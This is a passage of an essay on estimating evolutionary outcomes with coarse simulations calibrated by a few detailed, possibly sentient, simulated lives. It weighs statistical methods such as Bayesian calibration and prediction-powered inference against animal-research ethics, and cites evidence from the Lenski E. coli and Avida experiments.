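Luck also makes the estimates less precise. In a stable asexual population, each animal leaves one offspring on average, and if the counts follow a Poisson distribution (the usual one for independent random events), their variance is also 1. The average over fifty lives then has a standard error of 0.14. The emulator improves on this by combining information from similar animals, but even if the biologist pooled all 10,000 lives into one average, the standard error would be 0.01, or 1 percent. The real error would probably be larger, because offspring counts vary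 more when most young die early. She could instead emulate behaviour, such as how often a hungry animal shares, since one life provides many observations of it. But then her hand-written rules would have to determine how behaviour affects the number of offspring.

### Building on a rule she already has

The biologist probably has a rough rule for the number of offspring before she simulates any lives. In 2000 the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed a way to use such a rule:

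f_hi(x) = ρ f_lo(x) + δ(x)

Here x describes an animal and its surroundings, f_lo(x) is the number of offspring the rule predicts, and f_hi(x) is the average number in detailed lives. ρ is a scale factor, not a correlation, so it can be larger than 1. The last term, δ(x), is the error that remains after scaling the rule's prediction.

Suppose the rule predicts 1.0 offspring for a non-sharer and 1.5 for a sharer, while detailed lives give 0.9 and 1.3. Multiplying each prediction by a ρ of 0.8 and adding a δ of 0.1 fits both. If the rule predicts 2.0 for a third animal, the corrected prediction is 1.7. Two types of animal can't show that δ is the same for every animal, so Kennedy and O'Hagan modeled δ with its own Gaussian process. When the rule captures most of the differences between animals, δ varies little and the biologist can estimate it from few detailed lives. When the rule is poor,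 δ varies as much as f_hi does, and she needs as many detailed lives as she would without the rule.

Their next model adds parameters. In 2001 Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, considered simulations with unknown settings that researchers have to fit to physical observations. Chkrebtii (2018), in *Computer experiments and discrepancy*, writes the model as

y(x) = ρ m(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise

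where y(x) is an observation, m is the simulation and θ stands for its parameters. For the biologist, y would be the outcome of a detailed life, m the coarse rule, and θ something like the energy an animal loses when it gives away a meal. Kennedy and O'Hagan's observations came from the physical world, so detailed lives would take the place of physical measurements. The term δ(x) is the discrepancy, which, as *A Framework for the Bayesian Calibration of Complex and Data-Scarce Models* (2026) explains, remains even at the best parameter values.

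### Choosing the next life

The biologist can use active learning instead of picking all 200 combinations in advance. She simulates a few lives, fits the emulator, uses its uncertainty to choose the next life, and repeats. *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* describes how researchers score each possible simulation by how much they would learn from it relative to the computation it needs. They choose the input and the level of detail together, so they run a less demanding simulation whenever it would reduce the uncertainty enough for the computation it uses. The biologist could again use expected suffering in place of computation when scoring simulations.

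A life near a boundary can be more useful to sample than a more uncertain one elsewhere. Engineers estimating how often a structure fails learn most from simulations near the boundary between safe and failed, and the review recommends concentrating there. The biologist's boundary is where sharers and non-sharers leave equally many offspring, because selection changes direction there. Suppose the emulator predicts that sharers leave 0.30 more offspring than non-sharers in a rich valley, give or take 0.10, and 0.02 more in a crowded one, give or take 0.08. U-learning, one of the criteria in the review, divides each prediction's distance from the boundary by its uncertainty and picks the smallest result. That is 3 for the rich valley and 0.25 for the crowded one, so she should sample the crowded valley next, although its uncertainty is smaller.

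Suffering is harder to account for than computing time because it differs so much between lives. If the modeler ranks lives by dividing the value of each by its expected suffering, she will tend to avoid sampling animals that starve or get injured. Her emulator will then be least reliable for those animals, even though selection works largely through their early deaths.

### When a parameter absorbs the model's mistakes

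Including a discrepancy helps the biologist predict animals like the ones she sampled, but it doesn't ensure she gets the parameters right. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) demonstrated this with a simple machine that turns effort into work. The machine produces 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x) at effort x, because friction wastes more as it works harder. The model leaves out friction and predicts θx. The true value of θ, the machine's efficiency at very low effort, is 0.65. A biologist would make the same kind of mistake if her rule had offspring rising in proportion to food, when in the detailed lives each extra meal added fewer offspring than the last.

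In *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, a talk on this work, O'Hagan (2014) first fitted the model with no discrepancy term. With 91 observations at efforts between 0.1 and 4, the estimate of θ was 0.571 with a standard deviation of 0.012, more than six standard deviations below the true value. With unlimited data, the estimate would settle at 0.565 with no stated uncertainty. Observations at efforts between 2 and 6 would give 0.529, so the estimate also depends on where one samples.

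Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan then added a discrepancy with a Gaussian process centred on zero. The stated uncertainty became much wider and no longer shrank misleadingly as data accumulated, but it still missed the true value. Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, list their estimates:

| Discrepancy term | 31 observations | 61 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Could take any smooth shape | 0.535 | 0.533 |
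| Had to fit prior knowledge of friction | 0.641 | 0.638 |
| True value | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The first row misses because different pairs of θ and δ fit the data equally well. At an effort of 2, the machine produces 1.18. If θ is 0.65, the prediction is 1.30 and a discrepancy δ of −0.12 corrects it, while if θ is 0.53, the prediction is 1.06 and a δ of +0.12 corrects it. More observations would determine the machine's output more precisely, but not how to divide it between θ and δ. Only the assumptions about θ and δ can settle that division, and assuming that δ is centred on zero favours values of θ that need little correction.

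For the second row, they required the discrepancy to be zero and flat at zero effort, and falling at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019) concludes from their example that the bias can be reduced only by knowing the form of the discrepancy in advance. That may be a little too strong, since Li and Xiong obtained 0.629 with a different method, assuming only that the model's errors average out to zero at efforts between 0.2 and 1. When they assumed this over the whole range up to 4, they got 0.574. So rough knowledge of where the model is accurate can be enough, but the biologist would need an independent reason to think her rule is accurate for, say, animals with little food.

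A wrong parameter value may not harm predictions within the sampled range. O'Hagan's predictions at an effort of 1.5 improved with more data because the errors in the parameter θ and the discrepancy δ cancelled out. The error would start to matter if the biologist used her estimate of what the giver loses by sharing a meal in a model of another climate, without the discrepancy that had compensated for the error.

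### Outside the sampled range

More data no longer helped at an effort of 6, beyond the last observation at 4. O'Hagan judged the prediction there still acceptable, but predictions got worse at higher efforts. Far from the data, the Gaussian process can't estimate the discrepancy, so the prediction falls back on θx. By the formulas above, the machine produces 6.5 at an effort of 20, while a θ of 0.533 predicts 10.7. Even the correct parameter doesn't make a simple model safe to extrapolate, since the true θ predicts 13, twice the real output.

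O'Hagan's other example is closer to sampling only the founders of a population. An object in a hot medium warms up, then cools as the medium cools. He fitted a model with two parameters and no discrepancy term to 91 early temperatures, taken between times 0.1 and 1. The model predicted a maximum temperature of 19.4 at time 5.0 (standard deviation 0.47). The real maximum was 12.2, at time 2.24. When fitted to temperatures up to time 4, which include the turning point, the model predicted a maximum of 11.9 at time 2.52.

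Evolution keeps making populations less like their founders. If selection favours sharing, later animals will share more than any founder did, and so will their neighbours. The biologist may have sampled generous animals and generous neighbours separately but never together. *A Frequentist Approach to Computer Model Calibration* (2014) repeats Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan's conclusion that successful extrapolation requires meaningful definitions of both the parameters and the discrepancy, and accurate prior information about them. The biologist is unlikely to have such information for animals that haven't evolved yet.

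Newer methods may extrapolate better. Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, report predicting how mirrors for chip-making respond to temperatures far beyond those in their data, much more accurately than existing calibration methods. Their method still needs an assumption about the model's average error over chosen parts of the range, which they set to zero when they have no better estimate. Temperature is also a variable that their model already includes, but after a thousand generations, animals may differ from their ancestors in ways that the emulator has no input for, such as a new way to cheat.

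### How small errors compound

Even a very accurate emulator can give a badly wrong history, because the coarse run applies the same rule in every generation. When two asexual types compete and each has a constant fitness (average number of offspring),

ratio after t generations = starting ratio × (fitness of A / fitness of B)^t

Suppose sharers and non-sharers start in equal numbers and really leave equally many offspring. In a population so large that chance hardly matters, their numbers stay equal. But if the emulator makes the sharers 0.1 percent too fit, the ratio of sharers to non-sharers in the coarse run grows to 2.7 after 1,000 generations, 148 after 5,000, and about 22,000 after 10,000. By the end of the run, almost the whole population shares, when only half should.

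An error of 0.1 percent is also very hard to rule out. If offspring counts have a variance of 1, the biologist needs about two million lives of each type to reduce the standard error of the difference to 0.001. That is four million lives in total, or 40 percent of a detailed run with ten million. She could reduce the number by giving pairs of animals, one of each type, the same weather, food and predators, much like the paired runs in the previous section. If this removed 99 percent of the variance in the difference, 40,000 lives would be enough. Pairing will remove less if one different decision early in life sends the two animals to different places.

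Many errors don't compound like this. If sharers have an advantage of 5 percent, non-sharers will disappear even if the emulator is off by 0.1 percentage points. Selection can also limit the effect of an error. Suppose that when a fraction p of the population shares, sharers have a relative advantage of 0.1 × (0.4 − p). Their share then grows when it is below 40 percent and shrinks when it is above, so the population settles at 40 percent sharers. An emulator that makes sharers 0.1 percent too fit shifts that balance to 41 percent, where it stays however long the run lasts. Sampled lives are therefore much safer for questions about strong selection or stable mixtures than for long contests between nearly equal types.

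### Resampling, testing and correcting

Sampling lives throughout the coarse run can address some of these problems. Every hundred generations, for example, the biologist could pick animals from the current coarse population, simulate 1,000 lives like theirs in detail, and refit the emulator. Over 10,000 generations she would simulate 100,000 lives, compared with 100 million in a detailed run with 10,000 animals per generation. She could also take extra samples whenever the emulator's uncertainty estimate rises, since that often means the population has left the sampled range.

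That is still a large saving, but only for one coarse run. If she does a thousand coarse runs and they all evolve in different directions, she may have to resample for each, for a total of 100 million lives, as many as in one detailed run. If the runs pass through similar populations, they can share most of their samples. Resampling also won't reveal a new way to cheat if the coarse animals have no trait that could represent it.

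She should also keep some detailed lives out of the fit and check how well the emulator predicts them. These should include animals from the latest generations, because a test on animals like the founders shows only that the emulator works for founders. If she tests it on 400 lives with a variance of 1, the standard error of the average is 0.05, so she will reliably notice only errors of more than about 10 percent and would miss an error of 0.1 percent.

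A random sample of detailed lives can also correct the emulator's average. In 2023 Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference for researchers who have many machine-learning predictions but few measured outcomes. For an average, the estimate is

mean prediction over everyone + mean of (outcome − prediction) over a random sample

Suppose the emulator predicts an average of 1.04 offspring for the million animals in a coarse run. The biologist picks 10,000 of them at random and simulates each in detail, in the same surroundings. They leave 0.05 fewer offspring on average than the emulator predicted for them, so her corrected figure is 0.99, with a standard error of about 0.01. This correction has the same form as the unweighted one for whole runs and is unbiased for the same reason. She can't use the lives that active learning picked, which aren't a random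 sample, or the lives she used to fit the emulator. In later versions of the method, Angelopoulos, John Duchi and Tijana Zrnic added a weight that reduces the influence of poor predictions, and Zrnic and Emmanuel Candès showed how to split one set of measurements so that all of it can be used for both fitting and correcting.

In this case, the emulator only slightly reduces the number of detailed lives the biologist needs. Suppose that animals' expected numbers of offspring have a standard deviation of 0.2, and that luck adds a variance of 1. Even a perfect emulator of expected offspring then explains only 0.04 of a total variance of 1.04, or just under 4 percent. The biologist would need about 10,400 detailed lives without the emulator to match the precision of 10,000 with it. The correction is still useful because it shows how far off the emulator's average is.

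The correction keeps the average accurate over the animals that lived in the coarse run and could have been sampled, but it doesn't keep the course of evolution accurate. If a small error has already made nearly all the coarse animals sharers, the researcher's random sample will contain nearly all sharers. From the correction she will learn accurately how many offspring they leave, but not that half of the animals should have been non-sharers.

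She could instead correct each type's fitness in every generation and put the corrected values back into the coarse run. This would remove a lasting bias in the emulator if detailed animals behave among coarse neighbours as they would among detailed ones. But random error would remain. If she spreads a fixed number of lives over all the generations, each generation's estimate is noisier, and the final ratio is about as uncertain as if she had used them all at the start.

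An unbiased fitness estimate does not give an unbiased history either. Suppose sharers start as half the population and have a true advantage of 0.02 percent. Leaving chance aside, they should make up 88 percent after 10,000 generations. The biologist's estimate of their advantage is right on average but has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. If she repeated the study many times, one type or the other would exceed 99 percent of the population in about two-thirds of the repeats, and the final share of sharers would average about 58 percent. She would have to let whole detailed populations evolve to correct that average towards 88 percent.

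## The case for using no detailed lives

Sampling individual lives would take the biologist about 10,000 detailed lives, and correcting coarse runs with whole detailed runs could take a billion. Some critics think she should simulate none, for two independent reasons, one moral and one scientific. They argue that nobody may create an animal that can suffer just to use it as a measuring instrument, however few such animals there are. They also argue that she may not need detailed lives, because she can use theory and real organisms to judge which coarse results to trust.

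### Animals created as instruments

The moral argument comes from the debate over laboratory animals. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), the philosopher Tom Regan argued that an animal with beliefs, desires and a welfare of its own has a right not to be treated merely as a means to other people's ends. If he is right, a biologist cannot defend a small study by saying that a larger one would have violated the rights of more animals. A calibrating life is also an unusually clear case of using an animal as a means, since the biologist creates it only to compare its outcome with a coarse model's prediction.

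Regan was most confident that his criterion covered mammals more than a year old. That criterion would protect a simulated ape more clearly than a simulated worm, so someone who opposes all detailed lives needs a broader one, such as the ability to suffer.

Rules that make the practice kinder won't satisfy people who hold this view. In a review of Beauchamp and DeGrazia's *Principles of Animal Research Ethics* (2020), the philosopher Nathan Nobis compares such rules to principles for "ethical dogfighting". A critic might agree that those principles make dogfights less bad and still think that nobody should hold dogfights.

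A ban on detailed simulations of evolution would not interrupt anyone's research, because none exist yet. Critser and Locke (2024), in *How Should the 3 R's Be Revised and Why?*, object that some people who want to end animal testing have no plan for the transition, but that objection has little force here.

A better defense of calibration is that a simulated animal would never have existed without the study, so it is hard to say that the study made the animal worse off, whereas a laboratory could have left a wild monkey alone. In *The Six Principles, Philosophy, and Applying Human Ethics to Animals*, Savulescu draws a similar distinction between harming an existing individual and choosing which individuals will exist, and notes that many philosophers consider the harm worse.

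But Savulescu also proposes that researchers should create a sentient research subject only if they can give it a minimally decent life. He suggests that for a chicken this might mean living to sexual maturity, although he would allow an earlier painless death for especially important research if chickens lack significant self-consciousness. Most animals in a realistic simulation of evolution would fall short of this standard, because in many species most of the young die before they can breed. The biologist can't solve this by sampling only the animals that do well, because they would bias her estimate. If one newborn in fifty survives to breed and the population is stable and asexual, the survivors leave an average of fifty offspring each, while the average over all newborns is one. To correct her figure, she would need the survival rate, which she can't learn from the survivors.

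### A moratorium on artificial suffering

Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, calls for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He argues that we have no good theory of consciousness, and no theory of suffering that applies to anything other than a biological brain, so we can't calculate the risk of what he calls an explosion of negative phenomenology. By this he means a vast increase in experiences that the beings who have them would rather avoid. The increase might be irreversible, and he thinks it is unethical to take such a large risk when we can't calculate it. He wants research on the problem to continue during the ban, which could then end early or last beyond 2050.

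In his view, one such explosion has already happened, when evolution on Earth produced complex nervous systems. Suffering spread because it forced animals to learn and to keep avoiding harm. He doesn't discuss simulations of evolution, but a detailed run would deliberately repeat the same process.

Metzinger lists four conditions that a system must meet in order to suffer:

- It has conscious experiences.
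- It has a conscious model of itself.
- That model includes states the system wants to end.
- The system can't experience those states as mere representations, so they seem undeniably real.

If all four conditions are necessary for suffering, the biologist could try to block one of them and simulate detailed animals that don't suffer. Metzinger mentions the hypothesis that a system could keep the useful functions of consciousness while no longer identifying with its bad states. But he also thinks evolution rarely produced animals that experience their states as representations, because the extra processing takes more resources. An animal with one condition blocked might therefore behave differently from a normal one. The biologist would have built another approximation, and she would need to simulate some animals that can suffer in order to check it.

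Metzinger's ban would cover even one detailed life, if the biologist knew that it might be conscious. His reasoning applies less clearly to a small sample, because it depends on the size of the risk. Ten thousand short lives in a study with a fixed end are not an explosion of suffering, although nobody knows how intense each animal's suffering might be. His reasoning is stronger against whole detailed runs and building software that anyone could use to run billions more lives.

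Krzanowski (2024) replies in *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* that Metzinger makes a category error. We know that people and some animals suffer, but Metzinger attributes suffering to machines that nobody has built, without evidence that they would share it. Krzanowski accepts the proposal only as a general warning about uncontrolled AI development.

In this reply, Krzanowski attributes to Metzinger the claim that every conscious system will suffer, but Metzinger writes that we can easily conceive of self-conscious beings who don't suffer, and that we don't know whether artificial consciousness will ever exist. The comparison with animals is also less speculative for a neuron-by-neuron copy of an animal's nervous system than for machines in general. Still, Krzanowski is right that nobody has shown that any simulation suffers. How much the possibility of suffering should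 restrict research depends partly on how likely it is, and Metzinger gives no probability.

### Replacement before Reduction

In 1959 William Russell and Rex Burch published three principles for animal experiments. *Toward a common interpretation of the 3Rs principles in animal research* quotes their definitions. Replacement means using insentient material instead of conscious animals, Reduction means using fewer animals to get information of a given precision, and Refinement means making the remaining procedures less inhumane. Critser and Locke describe them as steps in that order. *Ethical and Scientific Pitfalls Concerning Laboratory Research with Non-Human Primates* calls Replacement the most important, because a researcher who achieves it doesn't need the other two.

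Multifidelity designs are a form of Reduction, while using only coarse runs is a form of Replacement. Because this ordering puts Replacement before Reduction, the biologist should first find out whether coarse runs alone can answer her question.

Computer simulation is a standard example of Replacement, cited in *No Pain, No Gain?*, which defends genetically altering most research animals so that they suffer less. But Russell and Burch define Replacement as using insentient substitutes, so a detailed run might count as another animal experiment. They also recognised "relative" replacement, in which researchers still use animals but cause them no distress. The biologist could do this by simulating detailed animals that are well fed and unhurt. She would learn how they share when food is plentiful, but not what they do when starving, which probably matters more for selection.

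The ordering doesn't rule out detailed lives when no substitute can answer the question, and in that respect it is weaker than the rights argument. It gives the biologist a reason to avoid detailed lives only if the scientific argument for coarse runs succeeds.

Reviewers could also make that argument impossible to win. *Ethical and Scientific Pitfalls* criticizes regulators and funders for often expecting alternatives to match or outperform animal tests, even when those tests give inconsistent results and have often failed to predict how people respond to drugs. If reviewers trusted a coarse model of evolution only after it matched detailed lives, each new coarse model might need a new sample of detailed lives, even though the detailed model would itself be unproven.

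### An upper limit on harm

DeGrazia and Beauchamp (2019), in *Beyond the 3 Rs to a More Comprehensive Framework of Principles*, propose a framework that would permit some animal research but limit what any animal has to endure. DeGrazia explains its six principles in the AMA Journal of Ethics podcast *Are the "3 R's" Enough to Express Respect for Nonhuman Animals*. DeGrazia and Beauchamp wrote the principles for laboratory animals, and the last column here applies them to the biologist's study.

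| Principle | Requirement | For the biologist |
|---|---|---|
| No alternative method | Use animals only if there is no other way to get the knowledge | Coarse runs must be unable to answer the question |
| Expected net benefit | The likely benefit to people exceeds the cost to people | A study of how often cooperation evolves may have little practical benefit |
| Sufficient value to justify harm | The benefit is large enough to justify harming the animals | The answer must be worth the suffering in the sample |
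| No unnecessary harm | Cause only the harm that the science requires | Leave out painful parasites if they don't affect sharing |
| Basic needs | Meet the animals' needs unless the science requires otherwise | Let animals go hungry only where hunger matters |
| Upper limits to harm | No severe suffering for an extended period | Exclude some lives even if they would be informative |

The upper limit separates this framework most clearly from a cost-benefit calculation. *Uncontrolled pain* describes a similar requirement as an absolute cap on suffering, although DeGrazia says "absolute" is a strong word. He and Beauchamp left "severe" and "extended" vague so that people closer to the research could define them.

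Suppose a review committee sets the limit at one hour of severe suffering. An animal that starves for four days would exceed it, but one that a predator kills within a minute would not. With sampled lives, the biologist can enforce the limit by ending the simulation once a starving animal has almost no chance of breeding, and recording that the animal leaves no more offspring. Laboratories call this a humane endpoint. Ending simulations this way adds little error if she can reliably tell which animals would have recovered.

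The limit is much harder to enforce in a whole detailed run. If one animal in 100,000 exceeds it, a run with ten million lives includes a hundred violations. The biologist could remove those animals early, but a starving animal still begs, eats and competes with its neighbours, so removing it may change how the population evolves. So this framework could permit many sampled lives but forbid the whole runs that make the statistical correction unbiased.

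A life below the limit isn't automatically acceptable either. Nobis points out that DeGrazia and Beauchamp present their principles as necessary conditions and don't say what else would justify an experiment. He also criticises them for giving little guidance on weighing harm to animals against benefits to people. NC3Rs, a British organisation that promotes the three principles, says that following them in full does not make a project morally right.

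### If someone will study the question anyway

A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, may think all these limits too strict. If others would otherwise study the question with a thousand detailed runs, a smaller study that answers it first could prevent far more suffering than it causes.

Savulescu describes a case where sacrificing a few to save many seems fair even to the people at risk. An epidemic makes everyone unconscious, and five people in six will die. Doctors can save five people by taking all the blood of one who would have recovered. Nobody knows in advance who would recover, so the policy raises each person's chance of survival from one in six to five in six. Savulescu would choose it, and he argues that people can reason about research animals in the same impartial way.

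Unlike the people in the epidemic, who already exist and are ill, the simulated animals will exist only if somebody runs a study. If nobody does, there are no animals to rescue. The consequentialist reply therefore depends on how likely the larger study is.

The calibrated design in the earlier example involved as much suffering as 104 detailed runs. Let q be the chance that it prevents a study with 1,000 detailed runs. On average it prevents more suffering than it causes if

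q × 1,000 > 104

so q must be above 10.4 percent. A sample of 10,000 lives, a thousandth of one detailed run, would need a q of only one in a million. If that were the whole calculation, refusing the sample would be hard to defend on consequentialist grounds.

Opponents answer that permitting a sample makes later studies easier. To simulate even one life, somebody has to build a working detailed animal, and the same software can then run a billion lives given enough computing power. A committee that approves 200 lives will also find it harder to refuse 2,000. Suppose the first study raises the chance of a later programme of 100,000 detailed runs by one percentage point. That adds 1,000 expected runs, which cancels the benefit even if the study was certain to prevent the original 1,000. A smaller sample hardly helps, because the software and the precedent would be much the same. These numbers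 are invented, and nobody has evidence for the real ones.

Metzinger raises the related worry that the research we need to prevent artificial suffering may be what first creates it, and that knowing how suffering works could help malicious people cause it.

Animal research gives some reason to worry about precedent. Researchers in the United States who plan a painful procedure must look for alternatives, but Critser and Locke report that most treat this as a formality, satisfied by ticking a box and writing a simple sentence. Nobis suspects that most defenders of animal research would say they already accept DeGrazia and Beauchamp's principles. Conditions on a practice can evidently become routine while the practice continues. This doesn't show that the conditions increased animal research, since there might have been more without them.

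The worry about capacity is strongest before anyone has built a detailed simulator. Once several groups have one and plan to use it, refusing to run a calibrating sample no longer keeps the technology from existing. The consequentialist then has a much better case for running the sample, though someone who holds the rights view would still refuse.

### Results that survive a change of scale

None of these trade-offs would matter if the biologist could show in advance that her coarse model leaves out nothing important. Population geneticists can do this for some results. They often save computing time by simulating a population much smaller than the real one, a practice called rescaling. In *The rights and wrongs of rescaling in population genetics simulations*, Johri, Pouyet and Charlesworth (2026) use theory to work out which results still hold after rescaling.

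Suppose a fraction q of the copies of a gene are a version that promotes sharing. Animals with two copies of this version have a fitness advantage of s, and animals with one copy have half that advantage. In a population of N animals that mate at random, with weak selection,

average change per generation from selection = s × q(1 − q)/2

variance per generation from chance = q(1 − q)/(2N)

The ratio of the first to the second is N × s. If the biologist divides N by 100 and multiplies s by 100, the balance between selection and chance stays the same, and the population goes through the same kinds of change 100 times as fast. For the same reason, she also multiplies the rates of mutation, migration and recombination (the reshuffling of genes between chromosomes) by 100. She then simulates a hundredth as many animals for a hundredth as many generations, which is a ten-thousandth as many lives.

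Some results stay the same, and others change by a known factor that she can reverse. Johri and colleagues' formulas give these values for a million animals with s = 0.0001, and for 10,000 animals with s = 0.01. The times are for neutral mutations, which don't affect fitness.

| Outcome | Large population | Small population | Small result, scaled back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a new sharing mutation takes over | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
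| Average generations until a neutral mutation takes over, if it does | 4,000,000 | 40,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Average generations until a neutral mutation disappears, if it does | 27.0 | 17.8 | 1,780 |

Rescaling works for the first two outcomes but fails for the third. A new mutation starts as a single copy, which is one in two million in the large population and one in 20,000 in the small one, so the rescaled run can't match its starting frequency. This changes the chance of taking over by a factor of 100, which the biologist can divide out. The average time to loss is 2 × (ln(2N) − 1) generations, which depends on the logarithm of N, so multiplying by 100 gives the wrong answer. The number of variable sites in the whole population's genomes has the same problem, although the number in a fixed sample of animals does not.

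In a simple case, a researcher can even calculate from theory how often sharing will evolve, without simulating any animals. Suppose a sharing mutation arises once every hundred generations and each one has a 0.0001 chance of taking over. A successful mutation then arises about once in a million generations, and the chance of at least one in that time is 63 percent.

But she had to know s. If it is 0.0002 instead of 0.0001, the answer rises from 63 to 86 percent. Nobody chooses s in a detailed run, because it depends on what the animals do when hungry, whom they remember and how they treat cheats. The theory predicts what will happen given the fitness of each type, but that fitness is what a coarse model of animals with brains is most likely to get wrong. Johri and colleagues' analysis doesn't show that a hand-written rule can replace a nervous system.

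The theory has limits within genetics too, and other researchers have found that rescaling can lead to wrong conclusions. After rescaling by a factor of 100, a harmful mutation that reduces fitness by 10 percent would have to reduce it by 1,000 percent, which is meaningless. Recombination rates also don't rise in proportion to the rescaling factor, because recombination can separate two genes at most half the time and extra crossovers between them can cancel out. With randomly placed crossovers, multiplying a map distance of 0.01 by 100 raises the recombination rate only 44-fold, from 0.0099 to 0.43. Researchers often rescale fruit fly simulations by 1,000, and Johri and colleagues estimate that these simulations are accurate only for regions short enough to hold about eleven genes.

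Sharing probably depends on many more genes than that. For such traits, Johri and colleagues recommend rescaling the strength of selection but not the trait itself. They advise caution because their derivation assumes weak selection and ignores some interactions between genes, and between genes and the environment.

When no theory is available, they suggest running the simulation with several scaling factors and comparing the results. The biologist could use the same idea without any detailed lives, by adding groups, then individuals, then simple memory to her coarse model. If the answer stops changing, she has some reason to trust it. But all her versions might leave out the same thing, such as an animal's ability to deceive.

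### Benchmarks from real organisms

She can also test coarse models against past evolution, or against evolution happening now in organisms without nervous systems. Laboratory evolution is the best source for questions about how often a trait evolves, because microbes reproduce quickly and researchers can start many populations from the same ancestor. Richard Lenski began such an experiment in 1988 with twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*. After about 31,000 generations, one population evolved to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, which *E. coli* normally can't do.

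One in twelve is a frequency measured across repeated histories, but it is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.2 to 38 percent for how often the ability evolves in that time. Researchers can narrow this interval by growing more populations, which raises little concern about suffering.

Microbes also cooperate. Some yeast cells release an enzyme that breaks down sugar outside the cell, where neighbours that make no enzyme can take some of the food. A coarse model that can't reproduce how these cheats spread probably isn't ready to simulate animals. Passing this test would still leave the model untested on cooperation that depends on recognising individuals or remembering what they did.

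Genomes and fossils provide evidence about animals with brains. Patterns of variation in genomes can reveal selection too weak to measure by counting offspring, because they reflect many generations. To use these patterns here, the biologist has to know which genes affect sharing. Fossils can show when bodies changed and how quickly, but they seldom preserve behaviour.

Both kinds of record come from one history of life. Suppose one coarse model predicts that cooperation evolves in 30 percent of histories and another predicts 90 percent. Its evolution on Earth favours the second model by only three to one. Lineages that evolved cooperation separately provide more evidence, but they are not independent repeats, since they share distant ancestors, many genes and the same planet. For traits that observers need, such as intelligence, even the three-to-one comparison is doubtful, because nobody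 would be around to record a history without them.

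## The case for running evolution in full detail

Some researchers would reject a few detailed lives as too few, because they think the biologist can't learn what she wants unless every run is detailed. A researcher who fills in the animals statistically replaces what she meant to observe with her own assumptions about it. Drescher makes the same argument briefly in remarking that statistical interpolation defeats the purpose, although Drescher calls detailed simulations "suffering factories" and describes them as a danger.

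The argument for full detail holds for mechanisms. A coarse run has no neurons, so it can't show which changes in a nervous system let an animal recognise a cheat, and no statistical correction can add that detail afterwards. But a handful of detailed runs might show those changes. A researcher would need a thousand detailed runs only if cooperation evolved in many different ways and she wanted to see the rare ones too.

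The argument is weaker for frequencies. To estimate how often cooperation evolves, the biologist only needs coarse runs that succeed and fail in mostly the same histories as the detailed ones. Defenders of full detail doubt she can get such runs, because a coarse model differs from a detailed one in many small ways and they think evolution magnifies small differences. Biologists have tested whether it does.

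### Replaying the evolution of citrate use

The best-known test comes from Richard Lenski's twelve populations of *E. coli*. The bacteria live in a medium with about twelve times as many molecules of citrate as of glucose, so any that could feed on citrate had a great deal to gain. Yet after 30 years only one population had evolved to do so, according to *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018).

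The ability might have needed only a single, extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or it might have depended on earlier mutations. Lenski's group freezes a sample of every population each 500 generations and can revive it later. In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) tested the two explanations by taking clones from 16 points in the successful population's history and letting evolution run again from each, thousands of times in all. If one rare mutation were enough, old clones should have succeeded about as often as recent ones, but only clones from generation 20,000 or later evolved the ability again. Some mutation had evidently made it possible for citrate use to evolve by then, about 11,000 generations before the bacteria began to use it.

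*Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) summarises later work that found a stranger history. Citrate use would have been slightly beneficial to the original ancestor. But early in the experiment, mutants that grew much faster on glucose kept taking over, and a rare citrate user couldn't compete with them. Citrate use was harmful on the genetic background these mutants left behind. Further mutations then made it slightly beneficial again, at a time when fewer strong competitors were appearing, so the weak citrate users survived long enough to improve.

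The review also describes replays from another of the twelve populations, in which one lineage had beaten another despite starting with lower fitness. The replays showed that the winning lineage was more likely to produce mutations with large benefits. A coarse model that recorded only each lineage's current fitness would have predicted that the other lineage would win.

Another laboratory isolated more citrate-using *E. coli* by selecting for the ability intensely and for a long time. So the figure of one in twelve partly reflects the conditions in Lenski's flasks, and a model with somewhat different selection could give a very different frequency.

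*Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* explains one way that such dependence on history can arise. Later changes depend on earlier ones if some mutations help only in the presence of others, but not if every mutation has the same effect on fitness whatever came before it. This implies that a coarse model that simply adds up the effects of separate genes would remove this source of contingency, though the paper isn't about simulation design.

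### Computer programs that evolved to do logic

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) describes an experiment much closer to the biologist's. It used Avida, a software world whose organisms are short computer programs that copy themselves with errors and compete for processing time. Each population held 3,600 programs and ran for nearly 16,000 generations, counted at the ancestor's copying speed. The ancestor had 50 instructions and could only copy itself. Programs earned extra processing time for performing any of nine logic functions, and more for harder ones. The hardest, called EQU, compares two strings of 32 bits and marks every position where they match.

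Fifty populations started out identical and evolved under identical conditions, but with different random numbers. EQU evolved in 23 of them. A sequence of sixteen mutations could in principle have produced it, but the successful lineages changed between 51 and 721 times before it evolved.

The researchers followed one lineage step by step. At step 110, a mutation destroyed one of the simpler functions and cut the program's fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever had that genotype. The next mutation in the lineage produced EQU, and the descendants took over the population. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared, so EQU depended on it. In three of the 23 successful populations, EQU depended on a harmful mutation one step earlier.

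This is strong evidence for full detail. A model that tracks group sizes and drops any tiny, unfit group would have deleted those two programs and with them the ancestors of the whole later population.

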